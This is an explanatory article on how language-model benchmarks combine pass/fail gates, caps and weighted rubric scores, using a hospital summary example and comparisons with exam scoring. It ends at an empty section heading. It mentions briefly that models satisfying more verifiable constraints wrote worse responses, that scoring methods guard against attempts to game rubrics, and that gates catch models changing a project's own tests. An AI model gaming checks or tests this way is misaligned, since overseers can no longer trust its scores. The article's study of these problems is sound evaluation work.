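# Pass/fail gates and rubric scores in benchmarks for language model output

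## What a gate is, what a rubric score is, and why they are often confused

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring the answers. When a task has a single right answer, a program can compare the model's reply with a key. A summary, a legal memo or a change to a large piece of software has no key, so benchmark designers break the request into separate requirements and check the response against each one. They test some requirements with code that returns 1 or 0, and grade the rest against a written list of standards, usually with a second language model as the grader. The designers then combine these results into one score. If the response fails a requirement, they can set the whole score to zero, however good the rest of the response is, or they can deduct some points, which the rest of the response may make up for.

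That choice can decide which of two responses wins. Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarise a drug trial for patients. The summary must be under 150 words, be valid JSON (a text format that software can read), include the dosage warning, and use plain and kind language. Response A is excellent but 162 words long. Response B meets every rule that a program could check, but it is dull and so vague that a patient would learn little more than that a trial took place. A grader might mark them as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

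| Requirement | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 0 | 1 |
| Valid JSON | 1 | 1 |
| Dosage warning present | 1 | 1 |
| Plain, clear language | 1 | 0.3 |
| Kind tone | 1 | 0.2 |

If all five requirements count equally, at 0.2 each, Response A scores 0.80 and Response B scores 0.70, so A wins. If the hospital then rules that an over-long summary scores zero, A drops to 0 and B wins with 0.70, even though the responses, marks and weights haven't changed.

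Real models also write responses like Response B. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares models on IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify. The models that satisfied more of the constraints tended to write lower-quality responses.

### The basic terms

Each requirement in the table is a *criterion*. A *code check*, also called a verifier, is a deterministic program that returns 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 otherwise. Code checks work well for word limits and JSON validity. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from code checks. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of what the paper calls "verifiable instructions", including word counts and JSON output. The paper's example of an instruction with no clear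 standard is to write "with a funny tone".

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a response. The word comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models and ask for explicit criteria, each of which a grader can verify independently. The grader, called the *judge*, decides how far the response meets each criterion. The judge is a language model or, in some studies, a person.

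Code checks and judges both make mistakes. A *false acceptance* passes a response that does not meet the criterion, and a *false rejection* fails a response that does. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts part of the line in bold. A program that looks for the exact string falsely rejects the email because the bold formatting adds asterisks to the line. To fix this, they added a second, looser check that also tries the response with formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. The looser check can cause false acceptances, since a response that is over a word limit may pass once the program has deleted a line.

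The remaining terms describe how the results combine:

- A *gate* is a criterion whose failure sets the whole score to zero, whatever else the response does well.
- A *cap* is a rule that limits the score to a fixed maximum when a given criterion fails.
- A *soft constraint* is a criterion whose failure lowers the score, but which other criteria can offset.
- A *weighted score* is the sum of the criterion scores multiplied by their weights, with the weights adding to 1.
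- *All-pass scoring* gives credit only if the response meets every criterion, so that every criterion is a gate.
- *Partial credit* is any score between 0 and full marks for a response that meets some criteria.

In the hospital example, A scores 0.80 with equal weights and no gate, and 0 with a gate on length. If over-long summaries are capped at 0.60, A scores 0.60, which is below B's 0.70 but well above the score of a response that got nothing right. Under all-pass scoring, both responses score 0, because A is too long and B fails on kindness if the judge must answer yes or no.

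### What "hard" and "soft" run together

Much of the research literature describes these differences with the words "hard" and "soft", which have at least two meanings. In mathematical optimisation, where the words are standard, an acceptable solution must satisfy every hard constraint. It can break a soft constraint, but this makes it worse, by an amount that can depend on how large the violation is. This distinction is about the consequences of breaking a constraint, and it corresponds closely to the difference between a gate and tradeable points.

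Researchers who train models to follow instructions often use "hard" in a different sense, to mean that code can check a requirement. The prompt that *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses to sort constraints labels a requirement "hard" if a script can measure it, such as "exactly 100 words", and "soft" if it needs subjective interpretation, such as an emotional tone. *VerIF* (2025) checks hard constraints with code and soft constraints with a language model. In August 2026, a prompt in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still defined hard constraints as rules that a program can check for compliance.

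In this second sense, the 150-word limit is hard only because a computer can count words, even if nobody at the hospital minds twelve extra ones. Kindness is soft, even if the hospital would never send a patient a cruel summary. Sorting criteria this way helps in deciding whether code or a language model should check each one. In the tests in *VerIF*, code was more accurate on the hard constraints, and a language model was better on style and content. But how accurately a criterion can be checked doesn't show how much failing it should matter.

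It helps to ask three things about any criterion separately: who checks it, what the check returns, and how the result counts.

Whether a program or a judge checks a criterion depends on what the criterion asks for. If the hospital supplies the dosage warning as a fixed sentence, a program can search for that sentence. If the model may reword the warning, a judge has to read the summary. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, call a criterion "mechanical" when a computation on the response text can settle it, and "semantic" when it takes reasoning about the content. Their judge handles both kinds, because it can write and run a short Python program to count the words before it gives a verdict. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, reverse the order for some of their programming tasks. A language model first adapts the tests to details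 such as the function names in a particular solution, and the tests then run as ordinary code. The two methods can therefore overlap, though most criteria in current benchmarks are clearly checked by one or the other.

The check may return 0 or 1, or a grade in between. A judge can return either, though it is natural to associate grades with judges and 0 and 1 with code. Chen and colleagues describe "atomic" rubrics, in which each criterion is so narrow that the judge decides whether it is met rather than how fully. *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning in finance and law, requires its criteria to be true or false. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, allows yes/no criteria, ordered levels such as a five-point scale, and unordered categories in the same rubric. Designers can also convert one form into the other. For code quality,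 Lu and colleagues have a language model score the proposed change, then count the criterion as passed if the score reaches a threshold.

A program can also return a grade. It could give full marks for length up to the limit and subtract a fiftieth of the mark for each extra word. Response A would then lose 0.24 of its length mark and very little of its total score. Most designers choose a pass/fail check for length because a request for fewer than 150 words sounds like a yes-or-no requirement.

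Whether a check should be a gate or contribute points to a score depends on the task. If the summary has to fit on a printed label, 162 words is a failure and length should be a gate. If it goes on a web page, length is probably worth a few points. The same program counts the words in both cases. Liu and Wang write that whether a criterion is a "hard rule", one that a response must meet to be acceptable, is "independent of how it is checked". A judge can therefore check a hard rule by reading the response.

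Even so, their hard rules are not gates. Each hard rule scores 0 or 1, and each quality principle scores from 0 to 100. The formula ranks responses by the number of hard rules they satisfy and uses the principles only to break ties. If length, JSON and the warning were the hard rules, Response B would beat Response A by three to two, however well Response A was written. But Response A would still get credit for the two rules it satisfied, and would beat a response that satisfied only one.

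The judge prompt in *OpenRubrics* (2025) links how much a criterion counts to whether it can be checked objectively. The judge must pick the single most important objective criterion, such as a limit of 50 words, as the "Gatekeeper", and cannot pick a subjective rule about quality. A judge following that prompt could give special status to the word limit but never to the kind tone. For a summary that goes to frightened patients, the tone may deserve that status more.

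Sometimes nobody has decided how the result on each criterion should count. Without weights or priorities, a list of criteria often cannot settle which of two responses is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" One answer names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other picks one option and stays within a 12-word limit. Each meets two of the four criteria, so one reasonable set of weights makes the first answer win by 0.70 to 0.30, and another makes the second win by the same margin. The result for the hospital's summaries also depends on the weights. If length has a weight of 0.40 and the other four criteria 0.15 each, Response A scores 0.60 and Response B about 0.78, so B wins without a gate.

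A judge that receives such a list may pick a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 400 comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and the rubric did not specify the trade-off. In 29.8% of them, the model's output omitted the extra assumption that its verdict needed. The hospital would then have a winner without knowing how the judge had traded off the criteria.

### Checker and role in current benchmarks

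Since the checker and the role are separate choices, four combinations are possible, and benchmarks use all of them.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets tasks for a model to carry out in a command-line terminal. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the benchmark's scoring as "test suite pass/fail". *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also tests code by running it, but splits each of its 100 programming tasks into weighted criteria, typically about ten, and awards partial credit. Deterministic checks alone grade 90 of the tasks.

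Judged criteria can also form either a gate or a score. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about leases, insurance policies and other professional documents. A language model marks every criterion pass or fail, and a response passes only if it meets them all. ResearcherBench, which Rao and Callison-Burch use to test their framework, has 65 research questions and 931 yes/no criteria. Each criterion is weighted from 1 (a nice extra) to 3 (a core finding), and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

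| | Failure zeroes the result | Failure costs points |
|---|---|---|
| **Code checks** | Terminal-Bench 4.0: the test suite must pass, according to Artificial Analysis | ExpertCrowd-SWE: Vrdoljak and colleagues give partial credit for executable criteria |
| **A judge checks** | GDP.pdf: Garre and colleagues require a pass on every criterion | ResearcherBench: Rao and Callison-Burch report the weighted share of criteria met |

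A benchmark can also fall in two cells of one row, because the same verdicts can be used to calculate both kinds of score. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions in IFEval but followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts. Garre and colleagues rank models by the all-pass rate and keep the average share of criteria met for finer analysis. In one set of GDP.pdf results from Surge AI, the company that built the benchmark, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 on the all-pass rate (25% to 23%) but trailed it on the average (76.76% to 76.94%). Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so the results are weak evidence about the two models, but they show that the reversal between Response A and Response B can happen on a real leaderboard.

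### Blockers and guardrails

Designers who do separate the role from the checker have not agreed on names for the roles, and "blocker" causes the most trouble. In FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to open-source software, a blocker is a criterion that a project's maintainer would treat as a hard stop in review, and Lu and colleagues give a solution zero if it fails one. Vrdoljak and colleagues also grade software changes by what a maintainer would accept, but failing one of their blockers only caps the score, for example at 0.60. They reserve "gate" for conditions that set the score to zero. If the hospital called its word limit a blocker, Response A would score 0 under the FrontierCode rule and 0.60 under that example cap.

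*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software documentation, records each criterion's priority separately from its scoring method. It gives the top priority, P0, to any defect that "blocks the patch on its own", but a P0 failure only caps the score at 60 out of 100. Benchmarks also use the word "guardrail" inconsistently. In DoGBench, a model that breaks a guardrail loses one point, and the cap also applies if the guardrail is a P0 criterion. In AutomationBench-AA, a set of office-software tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, a model that violates a guardrail gets no credit for the task.

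The words "gate" and "cap" avoid this trouble because they describe only the effect on the score. A failed gate sets the score to zero, while a cap limits it to a maximum. Either can depend on a code check or a judge's verdict.

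## What each scoring rule allows a response to trade

The benchmark's designers choose a formula to combine the results from the code checks and judges into a score. The formula determines how much each failure lowers the score and whether a response can make up the loss by doing well on other criteria.

In the common formulas, cᵢ is the score on criterion i, a number from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. The weights add to 1. The gate result, g, is 1 if the response passes every gate and 0 if it fails any. Σ means "add up over all criteria", and Π means "multiply over all criteria".

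| Rule | Score | What a strong point can make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σ wᵢcᵢ | Any failure, at a rate that the weights set |
| Weighted sum with pass threshold τ | Pass if Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ, otherwise fail | Failures with a combined weight of up to 1 − τ |
| All-pass product | Π cᵢ, where each cᵢ is 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| Gate times weighted sum | g × Σ wᵢcᵢ | Any failure except a failed gate |
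| Cap | If the capped criterion fails, Σ wᵢcᵢ or κ, whichever is lower | A capped failure, but only up to the maximum κ |
| Geometric mean | Π cᵢ^wᵢ | A low score, but not a zero |
| Gate first, rank afterwards | Remove responses with g = 0, then rank the rest by Σ wᵢcᵢ | Any failure except a failed gate |
| Two numbers side by side | g and Σ wᵢcᵢ, reported separately | Whatever the reader decides |

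### Weighted sums

If the hospital uses a weighted sum and gives the dosage warning a weight of 0.4, a summary without the warning can make up the lost 0.4 through clarity, tone and length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this formula the standard way to turn a rubric into a reward. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research practical questions from life and work, uses it with weights that human annotators assign.

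Several minor criteria can outweigh an important one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two responses to a question about the capital of France. One answers Paris. The other gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher when all criteria have equal weight. If correctness, the heading and the closing were the only criteria, the wrong answer would win by 0.67 to 0.33. In another example from the paper, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation, so a response that includes it gets credit three times and beats a more informative response.

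Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria in pairs and to calculate weights from the results. On six benchmarks, these weights identified the preferred response more often than equal weights did. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed, changed only the weighting and hierarchy used to combine them, and found no consistent improvement.

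However the weights are chosen, a correct answer is sure to beat every incorrect one only if correctness weighs more than all the other criteria together. That requires more than half the total weight, which only one criterion can have. If a rubric has ten criteria and the other nine count equally, correctness must weigh more than nine times as much as each of them.

Rubrics without weights have the same problem. Pan and colleagues also tested six openly available judge models, with reasoning switched off, on 1,345 comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and the rubric didn't say how to resolve them. Depending on the model, the judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of these comparisons. In 577 cases, the unsupported pick stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Pan and colleagues had banned choosing by the number of criteria met, but all 577 picks went to the response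 that met more criteria, so the judges were in effect using a weighted sum with equal weights.

Two variations on the weighted sum restrict trading without a formal gate. One is a penalty, a negative weight on something the response should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* counts any total below zero as zero, so a penalty as large as all the positive weights combined works as a gate. The other is to group criteria and award the group's points only if the response meets all of them. The hospital could group the dosage warning with plain language, so that a warning patients can't follow earns nothing. A summary that loses the group's points could still make up for them on other criteria.

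### When a pass mark gives one criterion a veto

A pass threshold can turn a weighted criterion into something close to a gate. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which experts write the grading rules for each task. Each criterion receives 0 or 1, either from an exact comparison with a reference answer or from a vote among several judge models, where a tie counts as a failure. The response passes the task if the weighted sum of its scores reaches the threshold τ.

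Suppose a response fails criterion i and meets every other criterion. Its score is 1 − wᵢ, which is the most that any response failing criterion i can get. If this is below τ, the response fails however good the rest of it is. Criterion i therefore has a veto exactly when

wᵢ > 1 − τ.

With a threshold of 0.8, a criterion has a veto only if its weight is above 0.2. Five such weights would add to more than 1, so at most four criteria can have a veto. A threshold of 0.9 allows up to nine, and a threshold of 0.5 allows one. In the hospital's original rubric, each of the five criteria weighs 0.2, so none has a veto at 0.8 and the over-long Response A passes with 0.80. Raising the weight of the word limit to 0.21 would make Response A fail.

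Failing several low-weight criteria can keep a response from passing, even when failing any one of them would not. At the same threshold, a response can still pass after failing one criterion with a weight of 0.15, but not after failing two.

The threshold also discards differences on both sides of it. A score of 0.79 counts for nothing and a score of 0.80 counts as much as a perfect one. Looram and colleagues report both the weighted score and the pass rate for four models on a set of mainly scientific and technical tasks:

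| Model | Average weighted score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 12.8% | 6.2% |

The order is the same in both columns. The comparison between models is rough because they produced gradable answers on different numbers of tasks, from 46 to 71.

### How much of the score survives an essential failure

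Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a measure of how cheaply a response can fail something important. *Failure score retention* is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one essential criterion and meeting all the others. When all the weights are positive and add to 1,

failure score retention = 1 − (smallest weight among the essential criteria).

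If a rubric has three essential criteria weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a response that fails only the heaviest keeps 0.5 of the score. A response that fails only the middle one keeps 0.7, and one that fails only the lightest keeps 0.8. Failure score retention is the largest of these, 0.8.

To fail every response that misses an essential criterion, the pass mark τ must be above the failure score retention. In this rubric, a pass mark of exactly 0.8 fails any response that misses the criterion weighted 0.5 or the one weighted 0.3, but a response that misses only the lightest criterion can still pass.

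Aich and colleagues calculated failure score retention for 60 human-written rubrics from two benchmarks of practical tasks. A panel of five simulated experts decided which criteria were essential. Average retention was 0.950, meaning that a response could typically fail one essential criterion and keep about 95% of the marks. Some of the rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria.

The figure of 0.950 probably makes the rubrics look worse than they are. Because failure score retention is a maximum, a single low-weight criterion that the panel considers essential can raise it. It also rises with the length of the rubric. Twenty equally weighted criteria, all essential, give 0.95 even if the author has done nothing wrong. The study also measured only the weights, not any gates. If a benchmark gates all its essential criteria, its failure score retention is 0 whatever the weights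 are.

### How a gate can reverse a ranking

Multiplying the rubric score by g prevents a response from making up for a failed gate with points on other criteria. *CARE* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, adds criteria that target attempts to game the score and multiplies the rubric score by the result on each one, which is 0 or 1. All-pass scoring treats every criterion as a gate, so the weights no longer matter.

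Designers can also build a gate from graded scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones, because in a plain weighted sum the additional criteria could offset essential failures. A response gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or below 1 on two or more of them. This rule tolerates one partly met essential criterion, but it can give odd results. A response that scores 0.9 on two essential criteria gets zero, while one that scores 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second keeps its weighted sum.

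A gate can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose model X has higher average quality than model Y, where quality is the weighted score on everything except the gated check, but X fails the gate more often. If quality and passing the gate are independent, a model's average gated score is its pass rate multiplied by its average quality.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.9 | 0.7 |
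| Share of responses that pass the gate | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score with the check as a gate | 0.6 × 0.9 = **0.54** | 0.9 × 0.7 = **0.63** |
| Score with the check worth 20% of a weighted sum | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = **0.84** | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = **0.74** |

Model Y wins with the gate, but model X wins with the weighted sum. For Y to win with a weighted sum, the check would need a weight above 0.4.

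The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since a model's most detailed summaries may be the ones that break a word limit. Dropping it can change the size of the gap in the example but cannot put X ahead of Y. X cannot score above 0.60 with the gate, because 40% of its responses get zero. Y cannot score below 0.60, because the 10% of its responses that fail can lower its average of 0.70 by at most 0.10, so at worst the two models tie. The weighted sum does not depend on how quality and passing are related, because it adds their averages.

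### The same choice in exams and decision analysis

Exam boards faced this choice long before language model benchmarks existed. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, Zieky and Perie distinguish *compensatory* scoring, in which a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another, from *conjunctive* scoring, in which a student must pass each area separately. In their example, the pass marks are 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra fails under conjunctive scoring but passes under compensatory scoring, because the total of 56 equals the sum of the two pass marks.

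Zieky and Perie think compensation makes sense in many academic subjects, because people are not equally good at everything. It also tends to be more reliable, because a total based on many questions depends less on luck than a score based on a few. Under conjunctive scoring, the least reliable part of the exam controls whether the student passes, and an inaccurate gate causes the same problem in a benchmark. But Zieky and Perie reject compensation when one skill can't replace another. In a test for English learners, for example, reading very well should not make up for being unable to speak.

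*Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* describes a strong belief among health professions educators that students should pass every part of an exam, even though compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable in statistical analyses. Some exams combine a gate with compensatory scoring. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a 62-item checklist for health workers in Nigeria who were learning to provide hormonal intrauterine contraceptives. To pass, a trainee had to perform every critical step correctly and at least 80% of the others. Trainees who failed could try again after further teaching.

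Depending on how strict it is, a conjunctive rule may change nothing or fail almost everyone. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 trainee surgeons at eight stations. Nine passed on total score alone, and the number was still nine when trainees also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight, so requiring a pass at every station would have failed 12 of the 13.

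Decision analysts, who help people choose between options on several criteria, developed a different kind of veto. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, review a family of techniques that dates from the 1960s. They compare two options on four equally weighted criteria, each scored out of 10:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
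| Option 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The weighted sum favours option 1, although it scores 3.1 points lower than option 2 on the last criterion. The analyst can set a *veto threshold* of 3 points. Option 1 then cannot be judged at least as good as option 2 if it trails by more than 3 points on any one criterion, whatever its other advantages.

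This veto depends on the gap between two options, whereas a gate sets a fixed minimum. The score of 5.4 would not trigger it against a rival with 8.0. Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't give each option a score, can leave two options incomparable, and can change how existing options rank when another is added. These are serious drawbacks for a benchmark, because a leaderboard needs a score for every model and shouldn't reorder the existing models when a new one arrives.

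### What a gate protects and what it discards

The best argument for a gate is that strengths elsewhere can't make up for some failures. If a patient takes a dangerous dose because a summary left out the warning, the summary's kind tone doesn't make up for it. A weighted sum gives the omission a weight that other qualities can offset, and any such weight is misleading if the hospital would never accept that trade. Vrdoljak and colleagues use gates for this reason in software tasks, for instance when a model changes a project's own tests.

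The gate also makes sense when a wrong pass does much more harm than a wrong failure. Zieky and Perie give the example of pilot licensing, where passing someone who should have failed is clearly worse than failing someone who should have passed. They point out that the balance is harder to judge in most academic settings, where reasonable people disagree because they have different values. The same is true of many benchmark criteria, including the hospital's word limit.

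When a response fails a gate, its score discards everything else the checks found. With a gate on length, an excellent summary of 162 words gets the same zero as a blank page or a rambling summary of 1,500 words. A developer whose model improves from blank pages to summaries that are slightly too long would see no improvement in the score. This matters little to a hospital that needs to know whether it can print the summary, but a great deal to a researcher who wants to know which of two weak models is closer to being useful.

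### What caps and geometric means concede

A cap limits the score of a response that fails a serious requirement, but does not reduce it to zero. Suppose a missing dosage warning caps the score at 0.60. A summary with a weighted sum of 0.95 drops to 0.60, one with 0.65 loses only 0.05, and one with 0.40 loses nothing beyond the points for the warning itself. The cap therefore limits how much good writing can make up for the missing warning, as a supporter of gates would want, and still allows a poor response to score higher than an empty one.

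But a capped response can outscore one that has no serious failure. A well-written summary without the warning gets 0.60, and a dull summary with the warning may get only 0.50. That ranking is wrong if the hospital considers the warning essential. The cap also gives the same score, 0.60, to every failing response that would otherwise have scored higher.

A gate is a cap of zero, so the lower a cap is, the more it behaves like a gate. In the example of models X and Y, suppose that every response has its model's average quality and that the capped check carries no weight of its own. With a cap of 0.60, X scores 0.78 and Y scores 0.69. Y scores higher than X only if the cap is below 0.30.

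The geometric mean makes compensation more expensive as a score gets lower. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, explains the difference from an ordinary average. A high score can fully offset a low one in an ordinary average, but a value near zero pulls the geometric mean towards zero whatever the other values are. Some benchmarks use the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. It divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. For scores of 90, 90 and 30, the ordinary average is 70, the geometric mean is 62.4 and the harmonic mean is 54. (*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle long texts, uses these three scores as an example and prints 50.6 for the harmonic mean, but its own formula gives 54.)

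The geometric and harmonic means both reward a model more for improving its weakest area. With equal weights, a small gain on a score of 30 raises the geometric mean three times as much as the same gain on a score of 90. It raises the harmonic mean nine times as much, because an area's effective weight falls with the square of its score, as *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, points out.

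With yes/no criteria, however, the geometric mean allows no trade. One zero makes the whole product zero, so the rule is identical to all-pass scoring. Designers can avoid this by replacing each zero with a small positive number, and *The Token Efficiency Index* uses 10⁻⁹. The effect depends heavily on the number of criteria, because each failed criterion multiplies the score by the replacement value raised to the power of that criterion's weight. With three equally weighted criteria, a response that fails one keeps 0.001 of its score, so the rule is nearly a gate. With twenty, it keeps about 0.35.

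The ranking can also depend on whether the designers apply the geometric mean to each response or to each model's averages. If the check in the X and Y example has a weight of 0.2 and quality has a weight of 0.8, applying the geometric mean to the averages gives X 0.83 and Y 0.74, so X ranks first. Applying it to each response gives zero to every response that fails the check. If every response again has its model's average quality, X then averages 0.55 and Y averages 0.68, so Y ranks first.

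The choice of mean hardly affects some leaderboards. *ATLAS* ranked 26 models with the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means. The first two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the harmonic one, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM* the correlation stayed at 0.94 or higher, even when the lowest score alone decided a model's rank. This may be partly because both benchmarks combine a few average scores per model, and an average over many tasks is rarely close to zero. A gate on individual responses produces many zeros, so these results are weak evidence that such a gate would leave a ranking unchanged.

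### Keeping the gate and the score apart

Designers can apply the gate first and rank whatever remains, instead of building the gate into the score. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known method that ranks options by their distance from the best and worst values in the set. In the original method, one unacceptable option with extreme values can stretch the scale and change the order of the others. *TOPSIS-RAD* first removes every option that falls below a minimum the decision-maker has set. It also caps each criterion at the level the decision-maker wants, so a surplus there can't make up for a weakness elsewhere.

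Filtering works well for choosing one response to use. The hospital can throw out every summary without a dosage warning and pick the best of the rest. Filtering is risky for comparing models, because the failures disappear from the average. If quality and passing are independent, X's remaining responses average 0.9 and Y's average 0.7, so X wins even though it failed the gate 40% of the time.

Reporting the pass rate and quality separately avoids this. Model X has a pass rate of 60% and a quality of 0.9, and model Y has 90% and 0.7. Neither is better on both, so readers must decide how much a failed gate matters for their purpose. A hospital that checks every summary by hand may prefer X, while one that sends them out automatically may prefer Y. However, two numbers don't give a single ranking, and readers may look only at the one they like.

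The designers also have to say which responses the quality figure covers. If it averages only the responses that passed the gate, readers can multiply it by the pass rate to get the exact gated score. With an average over all responses, they would have to assume that quality is independent of passing. For example, X might have a pass rate of 0.6 and average 0.9 over all its responses but 0.85 over those that passed, because its best responses tend to break the rule. Its gated score would then be 0.51, but multiplying the pass rate by the overall average would give 0.54.

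## How the number of criteria and checking errors change the score

Under all-pass scoring, a longer list of criteria gives a response more ways to fail. Suppose a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, and failing one doesn't change its chance of failing another. Its chance of meeting every criterion is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with ten criteria and 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, with twenty. In both cases, it meets 95% of the criteria on average. To meet all ten criteria 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

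The gap is small when the lists are short. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.5 instructions per prompt in IFEval. Raising GPT-4's 83.57% to the power of 1.5 gives about 76%. This is close to the result from Zhou and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 followed every instruction on 76.89% of prompts.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested longer lists. They attached between one and ten instructions to the same writing tasks and checked every instruction with code. These are some of the results with ten instructions, next to what independence would predict from the average:

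| Model | Average share followed | Followed all ten | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 0% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the success rates for each instruction predicts the all-pass rate well here, but only if those rates come from prompts containing all ten instructions. GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions when it received them one at a time, which would predict a 54% chance of following all ten. But each instruction became harder to follow alongside nine others. Across six models, predictions based on single-instruction prompts missed the true all-pass rate by an average of 34 percentage points, while those based on ten-instruction prompts missed it by 2.

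### When failures come together

Word counts and capital letters have little to do with each other, which may be why independence fits those results. Most rubrics contain criteria that are more closely related. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how the reliability of single steps combines, gives limits that hold however the failures are related. The chance of passing every step is at most the pass rate of the weakest step, and at least 1 minus the sum of all the failure rates. For ten criteria that each have a 95% pass rate, the all-pass rate can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the same 5% of responses fail every criterion, and 50% if no response fails more than one.

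Correlation between criteria usually raises the all-pass rate above what it would be if they were independent. Suppose a model meets every criterion on the easy half of the tasks, and on the hard half meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others. It still meets 95% of criteria on average, but its all-pass rate is 67% for ten criteria and 56% for twenty, compared with 60% and 36% if all tasks were equally hard. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) finds a similar pattern in real rubrics. A single estimate of each response's overall quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and pairs with similar wording were more likely to have some dependence remaining. Adding a near-duplicate criterion therefore does little to make an all-pass rule harder.

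A large gap between the actual all-pass rate and the rate predicted by assuming independent failures can come partly from differences in the number of criteria, as well as from correlation within responses. In AGENTIF, a benchmark of long instructions for AI agents with about 11.9 constraints each, GPT-4o met 58.5% of the constraints and followed 26.4% of the instructions in full. If failures were independent and every instruction had the average number of constraints, it would have followed about 0.2% in full. But some instructions have far fewer constraints than others, and Qi and colleagues reduce the number further by leaving out conditional constraints that a response doesn't trigger. If half of the instructions had 2 constraints and half had 22, independent failures at the same rate would give an all-pass rate of 17%.

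Uneven difficulty within a task has the opposite effect. If a model always meets nine criteria and meets the tenth half the time, its average is 95% but it passes only 50% of the time. Harada and colleagues found an extreme case in their programming tasks, which had up to six style rules. Given all six rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of them on average but all six only 1% of the time, because it stayed within the line-length limit in only 2% of its programs. Qwen2.5-72B averaged only 69% but followed all six rules 11% of the time.

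Pass rates can differ widely between criteria even when the average is high. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, submissions met individual safety criteria 94.0% of the time, but ten of the 362 criteria accounted for 39% of the failures. In the public part of the benchmark, 79.5% of submissions failed a criterion that required a plan to cover a child's school pickup. If that criterion were a gate, most submissions would fail the task because of it.

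Other gates have little effect on the pass rate, because responses that fail them usually fail something else too. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) counts the responses that would have been acceptable except for one rubric. Three rubrics often blocked a response on their own, while two others failed together with other checks. *EverydayBench* (2026) requires an overall score of at least 85% and no component below 3 out of 5. Dropping the component minimum raised the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs.

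### How a checking error spreads through each rule

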